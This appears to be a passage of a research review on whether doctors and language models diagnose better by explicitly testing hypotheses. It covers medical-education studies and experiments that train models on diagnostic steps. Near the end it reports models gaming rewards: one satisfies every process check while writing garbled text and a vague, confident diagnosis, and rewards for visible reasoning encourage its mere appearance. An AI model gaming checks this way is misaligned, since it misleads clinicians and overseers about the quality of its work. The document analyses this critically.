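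In a later experiment, some of the difference lay in how physicians tested their hypotheses. *Hypothesis Generation and the Coordination of Theory and Evidence* (Arocha and Patel, 1991) describes a study by Joseph and Patel in which endocrinologists and physicians from other fields worked through an endocrine case. The two groups did not differ in proposing hypotheses. The endocrinologists then confirmed and refined their first idea, whereas the others kept adding alternatives after they had named the right disease, even though the data could not distinguish between them. This finding doesn't support the idea of a general skill, since Joseph and Patel thought that good testing depended on knowledge of the field. An endocrinologist knows which finding would settle the diagnosis and when no such finding is available.

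### One case says little about the next

If diagnostic reasoning is a general skill, a doctor who reasons well about a breathless patient should also tend to reason well about a jaundiced one. According to Norman, Elstein's group found that success on one problem poorly predicted success on another, with correlations typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Elstein called this content specificity. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* adds that it appears even between cases within one specialty.

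A correlation of 0.2 means that one result accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. The consequences for testing follow from the Spearman–Brown formula. If the average correlation between two cases is r, the formula gives the reliability of a score averaged over k cases, meaning how closely it would correlate with the average over another k cases of the same kind:

reliability = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

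With r at 0.2, four cases give a reliability of 0.5, and it takes 16 to reach 0.8, a common target for examinations. With r at 0.1 it takes 36, and at 0.3 about ten. An examiner who watches a student work through only two patients, even in great detail, learns little about the student's general ability.

Norman concludes that it is misguided for examiners to scrutinise the reasoning on one or a few problems, and that counting right answers on many short problems is much more defensible. This is a strong argument for grading outcomes, at least when the aim is to rank people. A teacher who wants to know why a student keeps missing bipolar disorder still has to look at the student's reasoning.

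The usual explanation for content specificity is that diagnosis depends on knowing the particular disease. That is probably the main reason the correlations are low, but they could also be low because being right or wrong about one patient is a crude measure, affected by luck. By the same formula, if doctors' scores correlate at even 0.2 from case to case, some doctors will reliably do better over enough cases. Those doctors may know more about more diseases, or they may have a modest general skill. We can't tell which from the correlations, though Neufeld and colleagues found that the process barely changes with training, which is evidence against a skill of following the steps.

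### Reasoning from the findings

Guy Groen and Vimla Patel attacked the method more directly in 1985, with arguments from the philosophy of science and results from cognitive psychology. As Arocha and Patel restate the criticism, Elstein's group had treated hypothetico-deductive reasoning, an intellectual tool, as something that goes on in the mind. People mostly recall similar cases from experience, and even scientists and physicians make logical mistakes. Groen and Patel's side still thought doctors may use the method when circumstances require it.

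One account of expertise is based on the direction of reasoning. In forward reasoning, a doctor goes from the findings to a diagnosis. For example, a man has crushing chest pain that spreads down his left arm, so he is probably having a heart attack. In backward reasoning, the doctor starts from a possible diagnosis and checks whether the findings fit. The doctor might consider a heart attack because the pain is crushing, or an infected heart valve because the man had an infection last week. Hypothesis testing is backward reasoning. Patel and Groen reported in 1986 that successful diagnosticians reasoned forwards, and that novices and unsuccessful ones reasoned backwards. Arocha and Patel describe backward reasoning as slow and demanding on working memory, and say that people use it mainly when they lack the knowledge to reach the answer from the data alone.

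Arocha and Patel's experiment shows both kinds. Twelve medical students in their second, third and fourth years and one cardiology resident thought aloud about two heart cases, each presented on three cards. The first card pointed towards a diagnosis that later cards contradicted. One patient was a 45-year-old man with four hours of crushing chest pain, who turned out to have had a sore throat, a runny nose and aching muscles.

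After the first card, second-year students had on average 1.5 hypotheses, third-years 3, fourth-years 3.4 and the resident 5. When evidence contradicted their first hypothesis, all the second-years kept it, and ignored the findings that didn't fit or adjusted the hypothesis slightly to accommodate them. Third- and fourth-years used separate hypotheses to explain different findings. The resident started with the widest list, including a heart attack and a torn aorta, and narrowed it to one diagnosis that explained most of the data. Only the resident solved both cases.

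Participants at every level reasoned mostly forward, but the resident also reasoned backwards to solve the chest-pain case when the new findings did not fit. Considering more diseases did not ensure success. The third-years considered twice as many as the second-years, but none of them solved a case, while two of the four second-years did. These results can illustrate a pattern, but 13 participants are hardly enough to establish one.

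There is also a serious objection to the link between forward reasoning and success, which is that success may produce the forward reasoning. Norman reports that he, Kevin Eva and Lee Brooks traced the link partly to the way researchers had asked for explanations, often after the person had already reached a diagnosis. Someone who has solved a case will naturally explain it by going from the findings to the answer, while someone who is still unsure will go back and forth between possibilities.

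### The Calgary studies

The same problem affects the most striking evidence against the method. In *Diagnostic reasoning strategies and diagnostic success*, Coderre, Mandin and colleagues (2003) had experts and non-experts think aloud about gastroenterology cases, and classified their reasoning as hypothetico-deductive reasoning, pattern recognition or scheme-inductive reasoning. Scheme-inductive reasoning uses a mental road map for a particular complaint. A doctor with a scheme for difficulty swallowing works out whether the problem is in the throat or the oesophagus, then whether the cause is a blockage or failing muscles, and each answer rules out a whole group of causes.

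Norman reports that the odds of a correct diagnosis were about five times higher with schemes, and ten times higher with pattern recognition, than with hypothetico-deductive reasoning. For example, if hypothetico-deductive reasoning gave the right answer half the time, schemes would succeed about 83% of the time and pattern recognition about 91%. Experts did better than novices, and some complaints were harder than others, but the strategy predicted success independently of expertise and the complaint.

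A related study by Coderre, Harasym and colleagues (2004), *The impact of two multiple-choice question formats on the problem-solving strategies*, shows what the labels can mean in practice. It gave 20 gastroenterologists and 20 final-year students eight questions, each with a long description of a patient and a list of diagnoses. Afterwards, the participants explained to two judges how they had reached each answer. The judges recorded pattern recognition when a person went directly to one diagnosis and gave the others only cursory attention, and hypothetico-deductive reasoning when a person went through the options one by one.

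These definitions favour pattern recognition. Someone who knows the answer tends to go straight to it, and someone who doesn't usually has to work down the list, so the label partly reflects whether the person knew the answer. The questions also left out most of the method. Participants did not have to propose any diseases, and they had nobody to question and nothing to test.

The counts show when people fell back on going through the options:

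| Complaint | Gastroenterologists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Diarrhoea | 3 of 40 answers | 27 of 40 |
| Nausea and vomiting | 5 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Abnormal liver enzymes | 1 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| Difficulty swallowing | 1 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| All | 10 of 160 | 69 of 160 |

Coderre and colleagues considered the diarrhoea questions the most complex for both groups. They thought the nausea questions were especially hard for the gastroenterologists, because the causes were metabolic and so outside their specialty. The gastroenterologists used the strategy ten times, eight of them on these two complaints. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that people start testing hypotheses deliberately when they can't recognise the answer.

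That alone could produce a large gap in success. Suppose people correctly diagnose 90% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones, whichever strategy they use. Given 100 of each, they use pattern recognition for 80 easy cases and 20 hard ones, and test hypotheses on the rest. Pattern recognition then succeeds in 72 + 8 = 80 cases out of 100, and hypothesis testing in 18 + 32 = 50. The odds of success are four times as high with pattern recognition, although strategy has no effect on accuracy. With a sharper contrast between easy and hard cases, the odds ratio could easily exceed ten.

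Calgary researchers later included difficulty in their analysis. They gave 13 internal medicine residents eight questions, half straightforward and half difficult, and asked for either a short answer or a choice from a long list. Hypothetico-deductive reasoning was still associated with lower odds of success. This weakens the case that difficulty explains the association but doesn't rule it out, because a question that researchers class as straightforward may be hard for a resident who has never seen the disease. The residents also tested hypotheses more often when they had a list to choose from. This counts against Coderre and colleagues' suggestion that a person's strategy is a fixed trait, independent of question format. The students' change in strategy between diarrhoea and difficulty swallowing also counts against it.

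Elstein came to a similar view. Elstein and Schwarz (2002) argue in *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making* that doctors can solve easy cases by pattern recognition but need to generate and test hypotheses systematically in difficult ones. Whether a case is easy depends on the doctor's knowledge and experience, so a rash that a dermatologist recognises at a glance may require a general practitioner to test several hypotheses and order a biopsy. They also warn that in complex cases the first set of hypotheses often doesn't include the right diagnosis, and that a doctor can quickly become committed to one of them.

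Norman describes an experiment that shows what can go wrong when doctors rely on resemblance alone. Residents studied heart tracings paired with short patient descriptions. For half of them, the example of one kind of heart attack came from a 55-year-old banker, and for the rest, from an 80-year-old woman. Later, all of them saw a tracing from a 55-year-old banker with a different condition, left bundle branch block, which is a fault in the heart's electrical wiring. Accuracy was 46% among residents whose earlier example was the woman and 23% among those whose example was the banker. The patient's job was irrelevant to the diagnosis, and the residents were probably unaware that it had influenced them. This seems to be the kind of error that testing an alternative diagnosis could catch.

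### Telling learners how to reason

Experiments can avoid the problem of cause and effect by assigning the strategy. In an early example, *The Effect of Hypothesis Generation and Verbalization* (Sprafka, 1973), 30 medical students about to enter their fourth year solved three written patient problems. Some were told to form diagnostic hypotheses early, some were told to withhold judgement until the end, and some got neither instruction. Some also had to think aloud. The instructions had little effect on performance. But with three kinds of instruction, with or without thinking aloud, each group would have had only about five students, so the experiment could have missed anything but a very large effect.

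Norman reviews several later experiments, including one by Nendaz and Bordage that is closely relevant to symptom synthesis. Good diagnosticians tend to summarise a case in standard contrasting terms, such as "acute" versus "chronic" or "large joint" versus "small joint". The researchers taught students to do the same. The students then used many more of these terms, but their diagnoses were about as accurate as those of students without the training.

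Two other experiments suggest that combining strategies helps. In one, students were encouraged to reason forwards or backwards when diagnosing heart tracings, and a combined approach that began with backward reasoning worked markedly better. In dermatology, students who relied on pattern recognition were as accurate as those who first identified the features carefully. A later study added a group that began with pattern recognition and then checked its answer with a systematic search, and this group was about 10% more accurate. Eva and colleagues reported in 2007 that combined strategies also help novices overcome misleading information.

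In both experiments Norman describes, the successful learners started with a candidate diagnosis, which came from resemblance or a guess, and then deliberately checked it against the evidence. This is a small version of the hypothetico-deductive method, so the results give it some support.

Comparisons of whole curricula are a rougher test. Patel, Groen and Norman compared students from a problem-based school, which taught the hypothetico-deductive approach, with students from a traditional one. The problem-based students reasoned backwards more and elaborated more. Norman adds that they connected basic science with the cases better but were less accurate and made more conceptual errors. Henk Schmidt's group also found that problem-based students integrated basic science better, but found that they made fewer conceptual errors, so the poor performance may have been specific to the first school.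 Schools differ in much more than the reasoning they teach, so neither comparison can isolate the effect of the method.

Changing what learners know has had more consistent effects. Elieson and Papa taught one group how probable each symptom was in each disease and told another group only in words such as "usually". The first group scored about 70% on later cases and the second 58%. Woods and colleagues used the same materials to compare learning the probabilities with learning why each disease causes its symptoms. The two groups did equally well at first, but after a week the students who had learned the causes were about 10% ahead.

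The order of practice matters too. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* reports that students who learned to read heart tracings from a mixture of conditions did better on new tracings than students who studied one condition at a time. Mixed practice makes students compare diseases that look alike, so they may learn to do what the method requires without anyone describing it. Norman explains the weak results from teaching strategies by arguing that a strategy is a way of using a particular kind of knowledge, and is of little use without that knowledge.

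### Ordinary consultations

Most of these findings come from simulated patients, written cases or images. For *Clinical Reasoning in the Real World Is Mediated by Bounded Rationality* (2010), Ferreira, Ferreira and colleagues recorded 16 physicians, mostly heart specialists, at a referral hospital in Brazil. The recordings covered 20 appointments with patients, 16 discussions between colleagues and 10 interviews. The physicians' hypotheses did not change in routine appointments, so after the first four transcripts the researchers chose only complex cases.

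The physicians always began with broad questions not aimed at any particular disease. These were fairly standard within each specialty, so paediatricians asked about the birth and kidney specialists about the urine. One paediatrician explained that these questions give a direction, and that starting with specific ones would probably lead nowhere. Norbert Donner-Banzhoff, a German professor of general practice, calls a similar opening in primary care "inductive foraging". The patient leads the doctor across the whole range of possible problems, and the doctor narrows the questions only when something stands out. In the McMaster account, by contrast, physicians did not rely on a routine inquiry, perhaps because a simulated patient comes with a definite problem that the doctor can guess at quickly.

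Once a pattern emerged, such as pain in the lower right of the abdomen with fever and tenderness, the Brazilian physicians stopped exploring and looked for findings that would confirm it. They rarely looked for evidence against it. One paediatrician said that if they constantly thought about alternatives, "we would not be able to finish our clinic". Contradictions came from patients or colleagues, and the physicians first tried to explain them away. A heart surgeon disregarded a patient's complaint of leg cramps because it did not fit the hypothesis. Physicians considered other diagnoses only when they could not dismiss a contradiction.

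The doctors stopped once nothing contradicted the hypothesis. If they had explained away several awkward findings, they trusted the diagnosis less and took longer to accept it, which is roughly what a careful reasoner should do. They also found contradictions from colleagues harder to dismiss than contradictions from patients, and colleagues sometimes supplied the alternative diagnosis. In difficult cases, several doctors shared much of the testing that the method assigns to one person.

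Ferreira and colleagues did not measure whether the diagnoses were right, so the study can't show how much harm the search for confirmation did. It was also small, took place at a single hospital, and relied on physicians to recruit each other. But it suggests that practising doctors use the first half of the method, forming a hypothesis and using it to guide their questions, far more readily than the second half, trying to exclude that hypothesis.

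Studies of other health professions still often describe this kind of reasoning. Schultz, Virgara and colleagues (2026), in *Which Clinical Reasoning Models Are Used by Physiotherapists*, reviewed 40 studies of how physiotherapists, occupational therapists and some related professionals reason in practice. The studies most often reported hypothetico-deductive reasoning and pattern recognition. Nearly all had 33 participants or fewer, and the reviewers did not assess their quality or compare how well the approaches worked.

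### Consequences for language models

Research on doctors supports deliberate testing on hard cases, but it gives little support for treating the steps as a mark of competence. First-year medical students might well pass a check that requires writing a summary, listing several diseases and excluding some of them. The training in contrasting terms is also a warning for developers, because it improved the form of a step without improving the diagnosis.

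Grading the content of a step is more promising. In Neufeld and colleagues' study, the only process measure that tracked both training and results was a score for the students' hypotheses. Sun and colleagues measure something similar when they reward a psychiatric model for placing the right disorder high on its list. The research on students provides no such support for grading the logical rigour of an explanation.

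Content specificity is also a reason to test a model on many different diseases before trusting it with any. The correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 come from people, though, and may differ for a language model. Medical students have large gaps in their knowledge, while a current model has been trained on text about nearly every disease. If the model's main weakness is applying its knowledge, as the emergency department benchmark ER-Reason suggests, practice in testing hypotheses might help it more than it helped the students.

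A developer might save the deliberate steps for difficult cases, as experienced doctors seem to, but those cases are hard to identify. Norman considers it an open question how an expert notices that a problem doesn't fit the usual pattern, and the residents misled by an earlier case involving a banker presumably didn't notice. A system that tests its hypotheses only when its confidence is low would skip the test when a false resemblance has made it confident. Checking every diagnosis against at least one serious alternative would take a model a few seconds, whereas a paediatrician with a full waiting room may not have time.

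To find out whether the steps help a model, researchers need to assign the strategy, as the instruction experiments did, rather than observe which one it uses, as the Calgary studies did with doctors. If a model writes long lists of alternatives mainly when a case is hard, its longest lists will go with its worst results, even if the lists improve every answer. Assigning the strategy is much easier with a model than with a doctor, because the same model can diagnose the same patient under both instructions without remembering the first attempt.

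## Does training on the steps make a model diagnose better?

Researchers can test this by training two copies of one language model, one on cases with the diagnostic steps written out and the other on cases without them, and comparing their diagnoses. Sun and colleagues did this in psychiatry, and the copy trained on the steps correctly diagnosed 17 to 20 more patients in every hundred. However, their training texts also spelled out the criteria for each disorder, so the improvement may have come from learning more psychiatry. But in other experiments, the steps helped less. Training on the written path to a decision made decisions about cancer guidelines worse, and a comparison between rewarding the steps and rewarding only the diagnosis found no clear difference.

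### Right category, wrong disorder

Sun and colleagues tested 18 language models on their psychiatric benchmark, MentalDx Bench. On average, the models chose the right category for 68% of the 712 records but the right disorder for only 39%. Even the strongest models, now about a year old, did much worse on disorders than on categories.

| Model | Right category | Right disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.8% | 59.7% |
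| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.4% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 81.2% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | 83.2% | 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.7% | 29.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.5% | 14.8% |

Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to paradigm misalignment, meaning that the models jump from keywords to a disorder. But accuracy would fall anyway, because there are almost five times as many disorders as categories, and disorders in the same category look alike. For example, 97 of the records are mood disorders, which have seven possible labels, including single episode and recurrent depressive disorder. The best of the 18 models got 44 of the 97 right. The models may have skipped the steps, but they may also not have known exactly how similar disorders are distinguished in ICD-11.

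The researchers drew 20 wrong answers from each model, 360 in all, and had 12 psychiatrists classify 30 each by type of error. The psychiatrists attributed 25% to wrong inference, in which the model recognised the symptoms but drew the wrong conclusion. In another 22% the model listed possible diagnoses without identifying the right one, and in 21% it left out symptoms. Typing errors accounted for 7% and refusals for 4%.

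The review shows that most of the mistakes were medical, but it is weaker evidence that the models skipped the method. Only one psychiatrist classified each error, and nobody classified the right answers, which may have the same faults. A model can also list several diagnoses, as the method requires, and still pick the wrong one.

One of the published examples fits the theory poorly. A 39-year-old woman was admitted to hospital after six days of low mood and poor sleep, and psychiatrists diagnosed recurrent depressive disorder. HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, a medical model, compared bipolar type II disorder, depression, anxiety disorders and adjustment disorder. It chose bipolar type II because a relative had bipolar disorder and the woman might once have been hypomanic, but the past hypomania, which was the decisive fact, was a guess.

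GPT-OSS-120B chose single episode depressive disorder for the same woman, and Sun and colleagues fault it for overlooking her earlier admissions for depression. But the published record mentions only that this was her fourth admission, not why she was admitted the other three times. ICD-11 also requires two weeks of symptoms for a depressive episode, and she had six days. Unless the published version leaves something out, no model could have reached the label by applying the criteria to the record.

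### How the researchers made the training texts

Sun and colleagues started with 15,000 records from a medical centre, none of which was in the benchmark. They had also worked with psychiatrists to build a knowledge base of each disorder's definition, typical symptoms and diagnostic criteria. DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model, read each record alongside the 16 category definitions and chose a category. It then read the criteria for the disorders in that category and chose a disorder. Finally, it rewrote the record to match its choice, following instructions to remove symptoms that didn't belong to the chosen disorder and to make up any missing core criteria.

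A model wrote the reasoning last. It received the rewritten record, the category and its definition, and wrote a psychiatrist's inner monologue connecting the record to the category. It then narrowed the category to two or three suspected disorders. Finally, it received these disorders, their criteria and the confirmed diagnosis, and wrote the reasoning that ruled out the others. The supervised fine-tuning used 14,093 records.

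Nobody recorded how a psychiatrist had reasoned about these patients. A model wrote reasons for an answer it already had, using records that DeepSeek-R1 had edited to fit that answer. If the 34-year-old woman had been one of these patients and DeepSeek-R1 had labelled her with depressive disorder, it would have followed its instructions and deleted her ten days of high energy at 27. Excluding bipolar type II would then have been easy, because nothing left in the record pointed to it. A model trained on such texts practises exclusion mostly on cases without conflicting evidence, where exclusion is easiest.

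DeepSeek-R1 got only 55% of the benchmark's disorders right, so it probably mislabelled many of the 15,000 records, even though it was given the criteria. Rewriting does have the advantage of making a mislabelled record describe the disorder that its label names. This may be why the trained model outperformed the model that taught it. It also suggests that these texts are best at teaching the textbook picture of each disorder.

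### What the ablation compared

Sun and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5, an older open model. One has 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the other has 14 billion. The table shows how often each version chose the right disorder after each kind of training.

| Training | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.75% | 29.92% |
| "Direct training", without the steps | 42.56% | 47.44% |
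| Training with the steps | 62.78% | 64.47% |
| Steps, then reinforcement learning | 66.01% | 67.28% |
| Steps, then reinforcement learning with shifting weights | 67.56% | 70.08% |

Training with the steps added 20.22 points for the 7B model and 17.03 for the 14B model, though the paper's text gives the 7B gains as the 14B ones. The 14B model diagnosed 121 more records correctly, far too many to be due to chance. The finished 14B model beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by about ten points overall and got 56 of the 97 mood disorders right, compared with Claude's 39. Sun and colleagues conclude that "cognitive alignment", not size, matters most for automated diagnosis.

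Sun and colleagues call the comparison copy's training "direct training" but don't describe the texts it used. Presumably they were records followed by the name of a disorder. If so, the other copy was trained on much more than a procedure, because its texts also explained which features define the disorder, how long they must last and how neighbouring disorders differ. Researchers who study doctors attribute most of an expert's advantage to this kind of knowledge, so it could easily account for a large part of the gain.

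To help settle this, the researchers could train a third copy on the same records with the same criteria, but without the sequence of category, candidates and exclusion. They could also leave some disorders out of training. If the model learned a method and not just the criteria, it should improve on those disorders too.

The benchmark also suits a model that has learned the rules. The researchers removed patients with more than one disorder and records with an incomplete work-up or an ambiguous conclusion, and the models only had to pick from a list. Psychiatrists set the true labels by applying ICD-11, the main source of the criteria in the training texts. The benchmark is a fair test of ICD-11 diagnosis, but it gives little indication of whether the same training would help where a scan or a biopsy decides the answer.

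The paper's main example raises a similar doubt. About two weeks before her admission, a 31-year-old woman began to hear voices and believe that people were persecuting her. Claude Sonnet 4.5 diagnosed schizophrenia. MentalSeek-Dx, the trained model, chose acute and transient psychotic disorder instead, noting that schizophrenia requires a month of symptoms. That looks like the better reading of ICD-11, but the published true label is schizophrenia, so Claude was right by the paper's scoring.

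Claude listed acute and transient psychotic disorder and schizoaffective disorder as less likely, and gave reasons for excluding drugs, physical illness and mood disorders, so it hadn't jumped from keywords to a disorder either. If it was wrong, it was because it misapplied the one-month rule, which is a failure to know or use a criterion.

### Separating knowledge from procedure

Some experiments from 2026 do separate knowledge from procedure, though by adding components to a finished model instead of training it. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) describes a system with two such components. One looks up medical knowledge relevant to the case, and the other reviews each proposed diagnosis against the evidence before the model submits it. The researchers removed each in turn on 200 cases. These are the accuracies for three of their five models:

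| Model | Both | Review only | Knowledge only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.5% | 63.0% | 72.0% | 57.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.5% | 54.0% | 65.0% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.0% | 50.5% | 58.5% | 46.5% |

Across all five models, removing the knowledge lowered scores by 9 to 14.5 points, and removing the review lowered them by 3.5 to 9. The knowledge had to be relevant, since Qwen3.8-27B scored 64.0% with random passages and 63.0% with none. Premature closure, or answering too early, occurred in 15% of Qwen3.8-27B's cases with both components, 19.5% without the review and 47% without the knowledge. It depended much more on knowledge of the diseases than on the review, which is surprising because stopping too soon looks like a failure of method. The result makes some sense, though, because a model can't tell that a decisive finding is missing if it doesn't know which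 finding is decisive.

*GraphDx* (2026) gives procedure a larger role. It combines a graph of real medical facts with an engine that scores the evidence and plans the next question. On simulated consultations, Llama-3.3 alone had a diagnostic score of 7.51. Adding the engine raised the score to 8.00 when the model had to make up its own facts. Adding the real facts raised it to 8.39 without the engine and 9.24 with it. The engine therefore added 0.49 points with invented facts and 0.85 with real ones, which fits the finding from medical education that a strategy is of little use without relevant knowledge.

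### Hypotheses about four abdominal diseases

Stating a hypothesis may help more when the model has to choose the tests. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) describes LA-CDM, a system that starts with the patient's history and asks for tests one at a time. The researchers used the records of 2,400 real patients with appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel) or pancreatitis.

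Two agents, both run by the same 7B model, take turns. The hypothesis agent names the most likely of the four diseases and gives its confidence from 0 to 10. The decision agent reads this along with the findings so far and either orders another test or makes the diagnosis.

Training cycled through three objectives:

- Supervised fine-tuning taught the hypothesis agent to name the correct disease from whatever findings had come in.
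- Reinforcement learning taught it to state its confidence honestly. The reward is log c for a correct hypothesis with confidence c (on a scale from 0 to 1) and log(1 − c) for a wrong one, so a confident mistake is very costly.
- Reinforcement learning also taught the decision agent to reach the right diagnosis with cheap tests. The researchers scaled the prices so that ordering every test would cancel out the reward for being right.

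The paper compared LA-CDM with a model that received every test result at once and with ReAct, a plain prompting method in which a model alternates between writing a thought and taking an action.

| System | Mean accuracy over the four diseases | Tests per patient |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, untrained | 74.9% | $1,480 |
| LA-CDM, untrained | 64.5% | $1,522 |
| LA-CDM, trained | 81.3% | $1,296 |
| Trained only to name the disease, with every result | 92.8% | $3,793 |

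Without training, the two-agent design was about ten points worse than plain prompting. Hypotheses from an untrained agent may well have misled the decision agent. The last row shows how well a model can learn to read test results without ever stating a hypothesis. It isn't a fair comparison of reasoning, because that model was given results that LA-CDM would have had to order.

The most important evidence here is an ablation in which the researchers trained a version without the hypothesis agent and compared it with the full system, without charging either for tests. Mean accuracy was 78.5% without the agent and 82.3% with it.

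This difference has two possible explanations besides the value of hypotheses. One is that removing the hypothesis agent also removed its supervised training on the correct diseases. Because the two agents share parameters, this training could also have improved the decision agent.

The other is chance. The test set held about 240 people, a tenth of the patients, and the two versions differed in overall accuracy by 2.6 points, or about six patients. The researchers also retrained LA-CDM with slightly different prices to see whether hospital charges mattered. Accuracy on cholecystitis fell from 83.6% to 75.0%, and accuracy on diverticulitis rose by the same amount. Such small price changes seem unlikely to have caused this, so it is probably ordinary variation between training runs. Mean accuracy across diseases moved by only one point, which makes a gain of 3.8 points more credible than the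 changes in individual diseases would suggest, but a few repeated runs would have been better evidence.

LA-CDM also does less than the hypothetico-deductive method requires. Its hypothesis agent names one disease, without listing alternatives or ruling any out, and fits the standard of well-judged probabilities and tests better. Stating a hypothesis doesn't prevent premature closure either. In one published failure, the patient had cholecystitis, but the system quickly became confident of the wrong disease, asked for tests that didn't exist, and then gave its diagnosis without a reason.

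### Citrus

In *Citrus*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) followed the method more closely. They work with JD Health, a Chinese online health company, and trained a 70-billion-parameter model to reason as they had seen doctors reason. They say a model learns pattern recognition from large amounts of medical text and hypothetico-deductive reasoning from worked examples.

Two models produced the examples by working through medical examination questions with the answer options removed. The "reasoning expert" listed the known facts, proposed possible diagnoses and tried to build a logical path from the facts to each one. The "reflection expert", which had the correct answer, judged each step and guided the other model towards the answer without revealing it. They repeated this until they had discussed every possible diagnosis, and another model then rewrote the exchange as one person's train of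 thought.

On MedQA, a set of questions from the American medical licensing examination, the model scored 77.06% before training on these examples and 84.13% after training on 60,000 of them. Using 130,000 examples didn't improve the score further (83.74%). Reinforcement learning on pairs of better and worse answers brought it to 88.92%.

This design can isolate the effects of each training stage and of the amount of data, but not the effect of the hypothetico-deductive form, because the researchers didn't train a copy of the model on the same questions with only the answers, or with ordinary unstructured reasoning. They also mixed in reasoning about mathematics and logic. The best result came after they added 5,000 non-medical questions to the reinforcement learning, which suggests that some of the benefit was general.

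The Citrus results allow a rough comparison with another 70B model, which was trained on DeepSeek-R1's free-form reasoning, with no prescribed steps. That model scored 86.96% on MedQA, the main test, two points below Citrus. It scored higher than Citrus on the health questions in MMLU-Pro, a difficult general examination (72.9% to 67.5%), but lower on the researchers' own questions based on real consultations (57.1% to 68.4%). The two models differ in too many ways to attribute any of these differences to the steps.

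### When the right path leads to the wrong answer

Bhatt and Zitnik (2026), in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, made a similar comparison and described the training data for each copy of the model. They trained Qwen3-14B on questions from MedGUIDE, a benchmark that takes its cases from cancer guidelines and records each case's path through the guideline. One copy learned to give only the answer, while another learned to write out the path before the answer. Most of the questions concern cancer care rather than diagnosis, but a guideline's path resembles exclusion by criteria because each step depends on whether the patient meets a written condition.

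| Training | Accuracy of answers | Adherence to the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 47.2 |
| Answers | 78.0 | 53.1 |
| Answers, then reinforcement learning on answers | 80.1 | 54.5 |
| Answers and paths | 64.0 | 71.3 |
| Answers and paths, then reinforcement learning on both | 68.2 | 71.6 |

Adding the paths to supervised fine-tuning raised the reasoning's adherence to the guideline by 18 points but cut the model's accuracy by 14. Reinforcement learning recovered less than a third of the lost accuracy.

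Bhatt and Zitnik give two reasons. First, a correct path can end before it reaches the answer, for example at a test to order or an eligibility criterion, when the question asks for something more specific about the patient. Second, several correct paths can lead to the same answer. In their example, British and Brazilian guidelines for chest pain take different steps to the same recommendation on a blood test for heart damage. A model trained on one path learns to treat the other as a mistake.

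Both problems should affect Sun and colleagues' psychiatric records less, because the last step of checking the criteria is naming the disorder, and everyone uses the same criteria. This is a plausible reason for the opposite results, though the two studies also differ in their models, their training texts and probably in what the comparison copy learned. If it is right, training on the steps should help most where written criteria define the disease, and less in an emergency department, where a doctor can reasonably reach the same diagnosis in several ways.

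### Paying for the steps

Reinforcement learning allows a finer test, because researchers can start from one trained model and change only what the reward measures. Sun and colleagues used three rewards and changed their weights during training, so that the category counted double at first, then the list, and finally the diagnosis. Suppose an attempt earns 1 for the right category, 0.75 for putting the right disorder second on its list and nothing for its diagnosis. With the weights scaled to add up to 1, its partial credit falls from 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69 early in training to 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.44 at the end.

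For the 14B model, reinforcement learning added 2.8 points to disorder accuracy, and the shifting weights added another 2.8. Each gain is 20 records out of 712, which is near the limit of what chance could produce. Sun and colleagues preferred the shifting weights mainly because they gave a smoother training curve than fixed weights or a reward for the diagnosis alone. They reported no benchmark accuracy labeled as coming from the diagnosis-only reward, so the comparison that would test partial credit is missing.

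*Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a larger gain from a reward that also depends on ranking. A 7B model's final diagnoses were right 30.1% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 38.2% after reinforcement learning. The accuracy of its differential diagnosis rose almost twice as much, from 49.6% to 64.8%. This fits the concern that a model can earn reward on the early steps without improving its final diagnosis as much. The comparison doesn't show whether rewarding only the final diagnosis would have worked as well.

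A reward can also encourage the appearance of reasoning. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ClinicalGPT-R1*, gave 1 point for a right answer and 0.1 for a wrong one if the model showed its reasoning, and nothing if it didn't, even for a right answer. Their 7B model outperformed its base model in tests covering seven specialties, none of them psychiatry. The improvement did not extend to the psychiatric cases in MentalDx Bench, where the model chose the right disorder for 10.5% of the records, compared with 14.8% for its base model. Some of the shortfall may have come from the format of its answers, since the benchmark's scoring program requires an exact match.

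Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the cleanest comparison in *KlinikeBench*, a set of simulated consultations in which a model questions a patient, orders tests and records a diagnosis. They first trained Qwen3-4B on 1,235 successful consultations by much stronger models. On held-out cases, its diagnostic accuracy rose from 26% to 39%, and the share of essential questions it asked rose from 40% to 78%. They then trained two copies of this model further with reinforcement learning, on the same cases in the same order. They rewarded one copy only for the diagnosis, and the other also for asking the essential questions, ordering the required tests and respecting limits on its actions.

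After 30 training steps, the copy rewarded for the diagnosis alone was right in 44% of cases, and the copy rewarded for both the diagnosis and the steps was right in 42%. Both ordered all the required tests in 32% of cases. Fang and colleagues conclude that neither reward is demonstrably better. With 50 test cases, one small model and a short run, they could have detected only a very large difference, so a modest benefit from rewarding the steps remains possible. They also found that a model can satisfy the checks without consulting sensibly. In one case, a trained copy asked about every required topic and ordered every required test, but wrote garbled sentences and recorded a vague diagnosis with high confidence.

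Rewarding a model only for its outcome can make its steps worse. In *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026), a small model had to gather several kinds of evidence under a written clinical procedure and then assign a validity class. Training on the class alone raised its accuracy from 31% to 79%. But its F1 score for evidence, which combines how much of the right evidence it found with how much of what it found was right, fell from 0.35 to 0.18. Grading only outcomes would miss this drop, which would make the model much less useful to a clinician who had to check its evidence.

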